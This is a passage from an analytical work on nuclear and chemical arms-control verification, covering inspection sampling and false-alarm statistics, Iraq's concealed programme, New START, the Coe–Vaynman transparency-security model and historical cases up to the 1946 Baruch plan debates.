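Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they check a sample. Suppose a store holds 200 sealed containers, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. A state that wants a significant quantity has to empty ten of them, and it refills those ten with something of the same weight. Inspectors choose 40 containers at random and measure the contents.

Let N be the number of containers, d the number that the state has falsified, and n the number that inspectors check. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − d, n) of them contain only honest containers. The chance of catching at least one false container is therefore

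1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n).

With N = 200, d = 10 and n = 40, the probability of detection is about 90%. Inspectors open only a fifth of the containers, but the state escapes detection only if they miss all ten that would reveal a violation.

The result depends heavily on how many items the state has to falsify. If each container held 2 kg, four would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors making the same 40 checks would catch the diversion only 59% of the time. They would have to open 87 containers to get back to 90%. If a single container held a whole significant quantity, the chance with 40 checks would fall to 20%. The IAEA used the same two levels in 2001, planning for a "high" (90%) or "low" (20%) probability of detection.

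The calculation assumes that the state cannot predict which containers inspectors will choose and that measuring a false container always exposes it. An operator might remove a little material from every container, leaving changes too small for a quick test to detect. The most important assumption is that the cheating takes place in the store. If the state makes its plutonium at an undeclared site, d is zero, and inspectors have no chance of catching it by opening containers, even if they check all 200 instead of 40.

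### False alarms

A plant can appear to have diverted nuclear material when it hasn't. At the end of an accounting period, the opening stock plus arrivals, minus departures and the closing stock, should equal zero. In a plant that handles liquids and powders it rarely does, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. The IAEA calls the remainder "material unaccounted for".

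A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year might have a total measurement error with a standard deviation of 1%, or 8 kg. The Agency usually sets its tests to raise an alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing is missing, so at this plant it would ignore any apparent loss below about 13 kg. If the operator took 8 kg, the test would detect the loss about one time in four. Lowering the threshold to 8 kg would raise the chance of detection to a half, but would also produce a false alarm in about one out of every six years in which nothing was taken. This is one reason inspectors at large plants rely on cameras and seals as well as the accounts.

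Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the Agency runs 1,000 tests, and five of them cover a real diversion. If it detects 90% of the diversions and wrongly flags 5% of the other tests, it will get four or five true alarms and about fifty false ones. An alarm can therefore justify a closer look, but seldom an accusation. States that face many false accusations will want fewer inspections, and officials who have seen fifty false alarms may be too quick to accept an innocent explanation for the next one.

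### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*, scientists from Iraq's nuclear programme say it turned to secrecy in June 1981, when Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha. Iraq had planned to openly acquire the means of making plutonium, but now began to develop uranium enrichment at undeclared sites.

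Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, counts at least five methods of enrichment in Iraq's programme and puts its cost at more than a billion dollars. Iraq put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of it, so Iraqi engineers could learn it from published work. They could also build many of the parts themselves, and the main equipment was not on export control lists, so suppliers and customs officials had little reason to raise an alarm.

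Much of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings Iraq had not declared. Safeguards inspectors had seen three or four buildings there. Dimitri Perricos, who led an inspection team to the site after the 1991 Gulf War, recalled in remarks published by the Washington Institute that he found a whole research area the safeguards inspectors had never entered. Iraq was also building a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and a copy of it further north.

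Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, concedes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq's secret nuclear programme went undetected for a decade. But he blames the whole international community for assuming that states would honour their pledges and that inspectors need only check declared sites. The Agency also had little other information. According to an IAEA article of 1992, the press had speculated about secret work for years, but national governments held what little real information there was.

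The consultants of 1946 believed that no state could hide the whole chain of plants that a bomb programme needs. Iraq hid much of one, although the inspectors there had far fewer powers than the consultants had wanted for their Authority. But Iraq's programme had not got far. According to Iraq's own declarations, cited in the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, its electromagnetic machines made about 1.3 kg of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment far below weapons grade. It contained less than 70 grams of uranium-235, compared with a significant quantity of 25 kg.

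Iraq's quickest way to build a bomb was to use material that inspectors already knew about. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, its leaders ordered scientists to take the highly enriched uranium out of safeguarded reactor fuel and build a weapon within six months. The work was several months behind schedule when the January 1991 bombing campaign stopped it. Inspectors later concluded that Iraq might have finished a device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems, although a warhead for a missile would have taken much longer (Albright).

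Inspectors who could still visit the fuel would have had a fair chance of noticing the loss in time. But a government that has just annexed its neighbour and expects a war may not care much whether inspectors catch it. Iraq therefore illustrates both dangers, a long secret effort that escaped detection and a short dash for which detection might not have mattered.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed on a model for an Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then also declare its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there. They can wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium, and ask to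 see other locations when something in the declaration does not match their other information.

The Agency also began to judge each country as a whole, combining inspection results with trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and information from other governments. If it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

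Baute believes that with these powers inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That seems right, because they would have had access to the neighbouring buildings. It is less clear for Tarmiya, where inspectors would first have needed a reason to go. The Protocol does not allow the Agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", or to take samples across wide areas until its board has approved the method. States can also decline to sign, and a government planning to cheat has an obvious reason to decline, though refusing may itself attract attention.

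### Signals that cross borders

Some violations release a substance that drifts out of the country, where other states can detect it without anyone's permission. The sensors that detect such substances, along with satellites and the interception of signals, make up a state's national technical means, the tools it uses to monitor other states without their help.

The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test from its radioactive dust. The Soviet Union exploded the bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. Further flights gathered more, and chemists worked out from the mix of short-lived isotopes that it came from a recent nuclear explosion. A panel under Vannevar Bush agreed, and Truman announced the finding within three weeks of the first sample.

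Analysts had attributed all 111 earlier alerts to natural causes such as earthquakes and volcanoes, but the chemical evidence made the 112th convincing. The aircraft could detect only an explosion, so the United States learned of the Soviet programme after it had succeeded. This system would have worked well for enforcing a ban on testing, but its warning would have come too late to prevent a state from getting the bomb.

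A more recent case comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members had agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010, and they reported that output had been close to zero since 2006. Scientists kept measuring the gas in the air. They expected its concentration to keep falling at a fairly steady rate, with old foam and refrigerators still leaking some of it.

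After 2012 the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half. In *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, or 25%. They considered changes in air circulation and faster leakage from old products as explanations, but judged new production the most likely cause. The excess was greater in the northern hemisphere, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that it came from eastern Asia.

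In *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with weather models, to trace the polluted air back to its source. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes (plus or minus 3,000) higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the source of the rest because much of the world had no station close enough.

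In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers were openly using the gas. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and closed illegal producers. Two papers in 2021 found that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before the rise.

In this case, atmospheric measurements revealed what audits could not have found, because the illegal factories were in nobody's accounts. But the method was slow, and more than five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication. The ozone layer can recover from a delay that long, though a nuclear agreement probably could not. The method also requires a substance that escapes, lasts in the air and has few other sources. An enrichment plant releases far less, and a biological weapons laboratory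 may release nothing.

### New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, combined national technical means with on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors work inside the monitored state. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

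Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, giving the location and identification number of each. They notified each other whenever an item moved between bases or changed status. Each side could also carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile to check. The hosts opened it and let the inspectors count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

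The lists made these few inspections more valuable. Every missile had a number and a stated location, so any missile that an inspector or a satellite found in the wrong place was a discrepancy. An undeclared missile would not have been legitimate at any location.

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in 2022, and in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, it suspended what Perkovich's *No Losers* describes as the treaty's transparency process. Russia also stopped sharing data, and the United States withheld its own in response. Russia said it would keep to the limits. American officials still had their satellites and saw no large-scale breach, but the State Department could no longer certify that Russia was under the warhead limit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

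New START worked well as a technical system for about a decade, but it gave little protection against a government that decided to stop cooperating for other reasons. Russia's refusal to cooperate was obvious at once, yet it revealed almost nothing about whether Russia was hiding extra warheads.

### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of undeclared sites, but no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours.

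The United States has publicly accused several members of violations, but a challenge is risky for the accuser. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused has several days to clean it up before inspectors get full access. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can claim that they have cleared it. The accused may also challenge a sensitive American or European laboratory in return.

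The IAEA has had a similar experience. Its agreements allow it to call for a "special inspection" when ordinary ones are not enough, although it needs the state's consent to visit additional places. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the former inspector Kelley (2023) argues that the Agency has in practice forfeited this right by leaving it almost unused for some fifty years, with only two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Instead, the Agency avoids open confrontation by arranging "transparency visits", which both sides can present as voluntary.

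Private visits may resolve many doubts, and an unused right to challenge could still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. But after three decades without a challenge, a government deciding whether to build a secret plant has good reason to think the risk of one is small. Routine inspections avoid this problem because they happen on schedule and don't require an accusation.

### How much verification is enough

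No verification system catches every violation, so states have to decide how much risk they can accept. In 1950 the State Department argued that a control system that was only 50 or 75% effective would give "an illusion of security". In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, the political scientist Gallagher attributes the demands for "foolproof" verification in the first decade of the Cold War to unilateralists, who opposed any agreement that would limit American power.

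In the early 1950s, a State Department panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a different standard. Its members thought reliable international control had become impossible now that the Soviet Union had the bomb. They suggested limits on the number and type of weapons, with enough verification to reveal major violations but no more openness than the Soviet government could tolerate. Around 1960, a group of strategists near Boston, including Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, developed the idea. They called verification "adequate" if it would deter a militarily significant violation or detect it before it could do harm. By that standard, satellites and other national technical means were enough for modest agreements.

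In the 1980s, the Reagan administration called for a stricter standard, "effective" verification, which Gallagher places close to the unilateralists' "foolproof" standard. Administration officials argued that even small-scale cheating could give the Soviet Union an advantage, and that the United States needed proof strong enough to persuade Congress and the public to act.

Partial detection is more effective than the 1950 argument implies. If a secret activity has to run for four years and each year brings an independent 50% chance of discovery, the state has about a 94% chance of being caught, which might well deter it. But the years are not independent if inspectors never look in the right place, and inspectors have fewer chances to catch a state that needs only a few months.

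How much a violator could gain matters more. Suppose that under a treaty like New START one side secretly added a warhead to 40 of its 400 missiles. Ten random checks a year would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of them in the first year and 88% over two. Even if every check missed them, that side would have gained only 40 warheads on top of 1,550, which would hardly change the outcome of a war. If everyone else had given up nuclear weapons, the same 40 would give it a monopoly. Verification that is adequate for large arsenals can therefore be inadequate for abolition, which the negotiators of 1946 were attempting.

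Gallagher thinks calculations like these cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on political beliefs about the other side's intentions and about what nuclear weapons are good for. She is probably right that this is why the argument never ended, although calculations can at least show which violations would matter. Opponents of arms control can also demand strict verification to block an agreement. Some Reagan officials who opposed all arms control insisted on on-site inspections because they were confident Soviet leaders would never accept them. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them in the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles.

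## Why states refuse inspection

A government that means to keep an arms agreement seems to have every reason to let inspectors in. Its rivals could see that it was not cheating, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from this puzzle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and they ask why states keep paying when they could negotiate the same balance of power for less. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret is the usual answer, but it doesn't fully explain the spending, because a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. Showing them what is inside a factory is easier than proving how determined the state is.

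One explanation is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base and what other weapons it holds. States therefore face a transparency-security trade-off, in which they have to reveal enough to prove that they are complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage.

### A deal without inspectors

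Coe and Vaynman build a model with two states. State A monitors, and state B may arm. In every period they divide disputed issues worth one unit, and whatever one gains the other loses. If they can't agree, they end up in "costly conflict", which may be a war, an arms race or a campaign of sanctions. B can also secretly invest in arms in any period, which may or may not succeed. (The values below are invented.)

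| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Present worth of one unit received next period | 0.99, which makes the whole future worth 100 units |
| k | Cost to B of one period of arming | 1 |
| λ | Chance that one period of arming succeeds | 0.25 |
| τc | Chance that A detects the attempt when B is closed to inspection | 0.3 |
| τo | The same chance when B is open to inspection | Depends on how open B is |
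| VA, VB | What A and B each get if there is no deal | 55 and 35 |
| Wn | What B gets from conflict once it is newly armed | 67 |
| Wo | What A gets from conflict while B is open to inspection | 55 or more |
| S | What a deal saves, 100 − VA − VB | 10 |

A deal without inspection is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(Wn − VB) − k.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. With probability λ the investment works and B gets Wn instead of VB, but B loses k whether or not it works. In the example, the temptation is 0.99 × 0.25 × (67 − 35) − 1, or about 6.9 units.

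The left side is B's expected loss from arming. A will give B at most S for complying, because above that A would prefer no deal. B loses this reward if it arms successfully, because A then finds out, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. The square brackets contain the probability that B loses the reward. With a detection chance of 0.3, B's expected loss is only about 4.7 units, so B would cheat and A will not offer a deal. Better satellites could raise the detection chance to 0.6, which would make a deal just possible.

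Detection therefore has to be more reliable when a state can arm quickly or would gain a lot from arming. An advanced nuclear industry raises λ, so A has to watch such a state more closely. Dual-use technology lowers τc, because A finds it harder to distinguish cheating from lawful work. For both reasons, Coe and Vaynman expect that, without inspectors, states will find it easier to limit warships than cyber weapons.

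### Two limits on openness

If A can't see enough on its own, B can let inspectors in. Inspection raises the chance of detection from τc to τo, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. B must be open enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, but not so open that A would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces.

The second limit has its own condition:

1 + δWo − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)VB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

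The deal has to offer each side at least as much as it would get by breaking it. A could break it by starting a conflict while B is open to inspection, which is worth Wo to A. B could break it by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, which is worth about 41.6 units in the example. A total of 100 units is available, and the two sides have already shared the current period's settlement of 1 unit. The deal can satisfy both sides only if Wo is no more than about 58, so inspection can improve A's prospects by at most three units.

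Now suppose that each extra 0.1 of detection gives A three more units in a conflict. Security then permits a detection chance of at most 0.4, but assurance requires slightly more than 0.6, because A's better prospects leave less to reward B with. No level of inspection satisfies both, so no deal is possible. If each extra 0.1 of detection gave A only half a unit, at B's expense, a deal would be possible at a detection chance of 0.7.

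In the model, the two states could always make a deal if inspection revealed only whether B was arming, no matter how tempted B was to cheat or how slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. A deal would therefore leave A no weaker and save both sides money. On this view, fear of cheating prevents agreements only when something else makes a state unwilling to accept inspection.

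This result assumes that one period is short enough that B is unlikely to finish arming before A can react. If B had a 50% chance of success in a single period, its temptation would be about 14.8 units and its greatest possible loss 9.9, so even certain detection would not deter it. Nuclear safeguards have the same limitation when breakout takes less time than detection and response. The model also leaves out false alarms, which make deals harder to sustain because a state might be punished despite complying.

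The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. A ban on making plutonium and enriched uranium needs inspectors at a small number of large plants. A ban on turning the material into bombs might need them at many military bases, because the work is done on a small scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing. The severity also depends on what else the inspected state wants to hide. If private companies own the relevant plants and the press already reports on the armed forces, inspectors will learn little new. A secretive government whose army also protects it from its own people has more to lose from inspection.

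### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as proof that it was hiding something. The United States invaded in 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group then searched the country. It concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them after sanctions ended.

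American intelligence could not have settled the question without inspectors. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war, and Iraq hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 2002 analysts believed Iraq was still seeking the weapons, and they based this almost entirely on its having hidden them before. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them, since they knew Iraq was good at concealment.

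Coe and Vaynman draw on research by political scientist Gregory Koblentz to argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself from a coup. The United States was secretly helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which was in charge of concealing the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam personally.

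Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. This pattern alone doesn't establish the motive, because a government hiding weapons would also have kept inspectors out of these sites. Better evidence comes from recordings of Saddam's meetings, captured after the invasion, in which he and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Koblentz found no comparable evidence for the common theory that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran.

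The recordings are good evidence that fear of a coup limited what Iraq would accept. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This is less certain, because an American government that was trying to overthrow Saddam might have rejected any deal that kept him in power.

### The great powers between the world wars

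The naval treaties signed in Washington and London between the wars limited the size, number and guns of large warships and fixed ratios between fleets, but they provided for no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies or newspapers would report it. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspecting the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but they would notice one large enough to matter.

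The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly expand its army. Even French officials, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that Allied supervisors had successfully checked such limits in Germany after the First World War, but Germany had just been defeated and could not refuse inspection.

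France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, and Britain resisted them. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", a risk Britain could accept only as long as other countries didn't know. France relied on Britain's promise in the Locarno Treaty to help defend it against Germany, and ministers worried that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how weak British forces were. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about their defences in the Philippines.

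The British papers are unusually direct evidence because they record what officials told one another in private. They only partly match the model, in which secrets are dangerous because a rival might exploit them. Britain also worried about losing an ally's trust.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers could have avoided inspections by banning all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban, because any vehicle would have been a violation. The American consultants of 1946 used the same approach when they proposed to outlaw every national uranium mine. A ban was acceptable for uranium, which had few civilian uses at the time, but banning cars and lorries would have ruined the civilian economy.

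### The Soviet Union in 1946

Stalin's government was far more secretive than the British government. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, and his government saw extensive foreign access as a fundamental risk. Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed how much uranium the country had. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any system that could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

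In 1946, a list of Soviet mines, laboratories and plants could also have served as a list of targets for the United States, the only country with atomic bombs. The clearest evidence that Soviet leaders feared this is a top secret 1963 paper for the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It concluded that the main Soviet objection to inspection was military, because access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and help the United States destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike. The second objection was political, as Soviet leaders did not want anyone on their territory with authority they did not control. The paper gives an American view of Soviet motives 17 years after the Baruch Plan, so it supports this explanation for 1946 but does not prove it.

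The United States also had secrets to protect. International control might have revealed how few bombs it had, and technical information could have helped Soviet engineers struggling to build their first reactor. A 1951 CIA estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their online appendix, described the same trade-off, in which more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions because Soviet society was so closed.

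Soviet governments accepted inspection when it would reveal little. In June 1947 they proposed periodic inspection of declared atomic plants, and in 1959 they agreed to inspections in Antarctica because these posed no threat to their military secrets. But in the test ban talks they rejected compulsory inspections as a cover for espionage. Seismic instruments alone could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

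This pattern fits the trade-off well, but the trade-off may not have decided the outcome in 1946. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control once he had committed to building a bomb. Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. If so, Stalin would have had a reason to keep out even inspectors who could learn only whether he was building a bomb.

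### Missiles that satellites could and could not see

The freeze on missiles and bombers that the two powers discussed in 1964 is a more useful test, because they later agreed to something similar. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change to military missiles becoming more distinct from space rockets. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman put more weight on better satellites. In the model, both developments raise τc, the chance of detecting a violation without inspectors.

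The United States publicly asked for extensive inspections of the freeze, but its officials privately feared that inspectors would learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. They concluded that inspections of production plants were not in the American interest, but also that they could not check Soviet compliance without them. By the time of the SALT I agreement in 1972, satellites could reliably count launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead.

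That change in what they limited is good evidence that monitoring shaped the agreement, but weaker evidence that monitoring made the agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the freeze in 1964, which would have locked in its smaller arsenal.

Satellites alone could not verify the INF Treaty of 1987, because the intermediate-range missiles it covered were small and crews could move them at night on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA suggested abandoning on-site inspection.

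A Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage but different second stages. Inspectors could have told the missiles apart by opening every container that left the factory, but they would have learned far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would accept.

American engineers found a way around this. Inspectors would stay at the factory gate and use an X-ray sensor to measure the second stage inside its closed container. The measurements showed whether the missile was an SS-20 but revealed little else about it. Each side let the other monitor the gate of one factory. The treaty also allowed short-notice inspections and let inspectors watch the missiles being destroyed. Soviet officials still complained later that the sensor was producing images several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

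The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the danger of inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would see the weakness and disorder of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspection had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

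Coe and Vaynman interpret this as Soviet leaders discovering that the trade-off was milder than they had believed. The sensor supports this interpretation, because it reduced what each side had to reveal. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted an agreement and could use inspections to gain more control over his armed forces. One case can't show whether the sensor would have made the treaty possible without Gorbachev.

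### Other reasons for failure

Gallagher and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over verification are difficult only because of the trade-off between transparency and security. If inspection posed no security risk, a government could accept as much of it as its most suspicious critics wanted.

This reply works for critics who sincerely want better verification, but no amount would satisfy those who demand it to block a treaty. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Officials within one government can also disagree about how risky inspection is. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unrestricted inspection of government sites under a chemical weapons treaty, while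 the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected.

Governments may also prefer to win an arms race. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that states often use arms control to gain an advantage. His example is the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Melvin Laird, the US secretary of defence, and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better system than the Soviet Union could build. They insisted on keeping the right to test and accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify because any test would have been a violation.

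Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost. That is true if both sides agree on who would win, as the model assumes, but real governments can both be optimistic. In the example above, conflict gives A 55 units and B 35. If A instead expected 65 and B expected 40, they would demand 105 units in total when there are only 100 to share. No deal would satisfy both, even if inspectors could protect every secret.

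Maurer also shows how such differences can help negotiators. Some American officials supported the 1972 treaty because they thought missile defences were dangerous. Laird and Packard supported it because Congress would not then pay for a large system, and the treaty would hold the Soviet Union back until the United States was ready to build one. The two groups could agree on the same text because they expected different things from it.

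Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that states refuse inspection because their aims are incompatible. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China want to replace it and are building weapons to do so. He therefore does not expect greater transparency to change their minds. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least.

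Opposed aims can't be the whole explanation, because the states in the model want opposite things and can still gain by avoiding the cost of arming. The United States and the Soviet Union also reached agreements while they were rivals. Trachtenberg replies that the Soviet Union used those agreements to seek advantage and often cheated, and a Russian violation led the United States to leave the INF Treaty. His argument is strongest when a state values the new weapons more than anything a deal could offer. Whether a state does so depends on the weapon and the period, so his argument does not show that arms control must always fail.

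The trade-off therefore explains some refusals better than others. The British papers and the Iraqi recordings show governments worrying in private about what inspectors would see. Soviet records from the Cold War are thinner, and more of the evidence comes from American analysts or later memoirs. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Their cases were therefore important, but the trade-off may have caused only part of that spending.

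### Inspections that protect secrets

The simplest way to reduce the trade-off is to limit something that has few secrets nearby. Coe and Vaynman cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an example. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but, by their account, no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Inspectors at the bases might have gathered information for a future American attack, so Iran might have refused a stricter agreement that closed what critics saw as a gap.

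States can also have a third party carry out inspections and report only whether a state has complied, so its rival never sees what else the inspectors learn. This would solve the problem if both sides trusted the inspectors to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of UNSCOM shows why a state might not trust them.

Another method, managed access, lets inspectors into a sensitive site while the host hides whatever they don't need to see. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, turn off computers and offer a random selection of rooms. No state has used these rules in an actual challenge inspection. New START provides better evidence, because its inspectors counted covered warheads for about a decade without seeing their design.

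Inspectors who only count covered objects cannot tell whether they are warheads, so a state could hand over dummies for destruction and keep the real ones. Radiation measurements can expose a dummy, but they can also reveal how a real warhead works. To prevent this, a device called an information barrier takes the measurements, compares them with agreed values, and shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors that the host has not rigged it to show green. Laboratories have built prototypes, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm that a warhead is real.

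Physicists have also designed a test that never records the secret. Inspectors first choose a warhead they have good reason to think is real, such as one taken from a deployed missile, and then compare other items with it. Suppose that at one point 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead and reach a detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. The host preloads the detectors at every other point to reach the same total, so a matching item gives 1,000 everywhere, apart from random variation. The inspectors learn only that the two items match. They also choose at random which set of preloaded detectors to use with which item, so the host can't prepare one set to suit a fake. Researchers have tested the principle on stand-in objects, and some proposals for checking AI systems use it.

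All these methods work best at sites the host has already declared. They are less useful for finding hidden weapons, because inspectors who suspect an undeclared site have to choose where to go, and even that choice can expose a secret. A host can cover a warhead in a known bunker much more easily than it can hide everything sensitive in a whole country.

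## Unequal stockpiles and the order of steps

Unequal stockpiles would have made agreement difficult in 1946 even if inspectors could have protected every secret. The United States would have had to give up atomic bombs it already owned, while the Soviet Union, which had none, would have had to give up the chance to build them and show foreigners its mines and laboratories. Whichever side gave something up first would have been worse off if the agreement then collapsed.

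States with similar arsenals can avoid much of this problem by dismantling the same number of weapons at the same time. When one side starts with more weapons, materials or know-how (a stockpile asymmetry), the two sides have to trade different kinds of concessions and agree on what each is worth.

### How many bombs the United States had

The American monopoly rested on very few weapons. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives these figures:

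| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Built that year | Retired that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 135 |

Even these numbers may overstate the early stockpile. In the spring of 1947 it probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) puts the American peak at 31,255 warheads, in 1967.

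The US government kept the size of its stockpile secret, so Soviet negotiators could not know how few weapons they were asking it to destroy. The United States would also have had to give up more as the talks went on, because its stockpile grew nearly nineteenfold between 1946 and 1949.

### The dispute over stages

The five consultants who wrote the American plan had not wanted to set out stages. According to Wu, their first draft said little about timing except that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Acheson's committee insisted on more detail. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out so that Americans could see where they would stand if another country "doublecrossed" them. Acheson saw the first stage as a test of good faith, and the United States would go no further if other countries failed it.

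The consultants worried that a section on stages would imply distrust and make the plan look like an American product. They wrote it anyway because they expected that someone else would if they refused.

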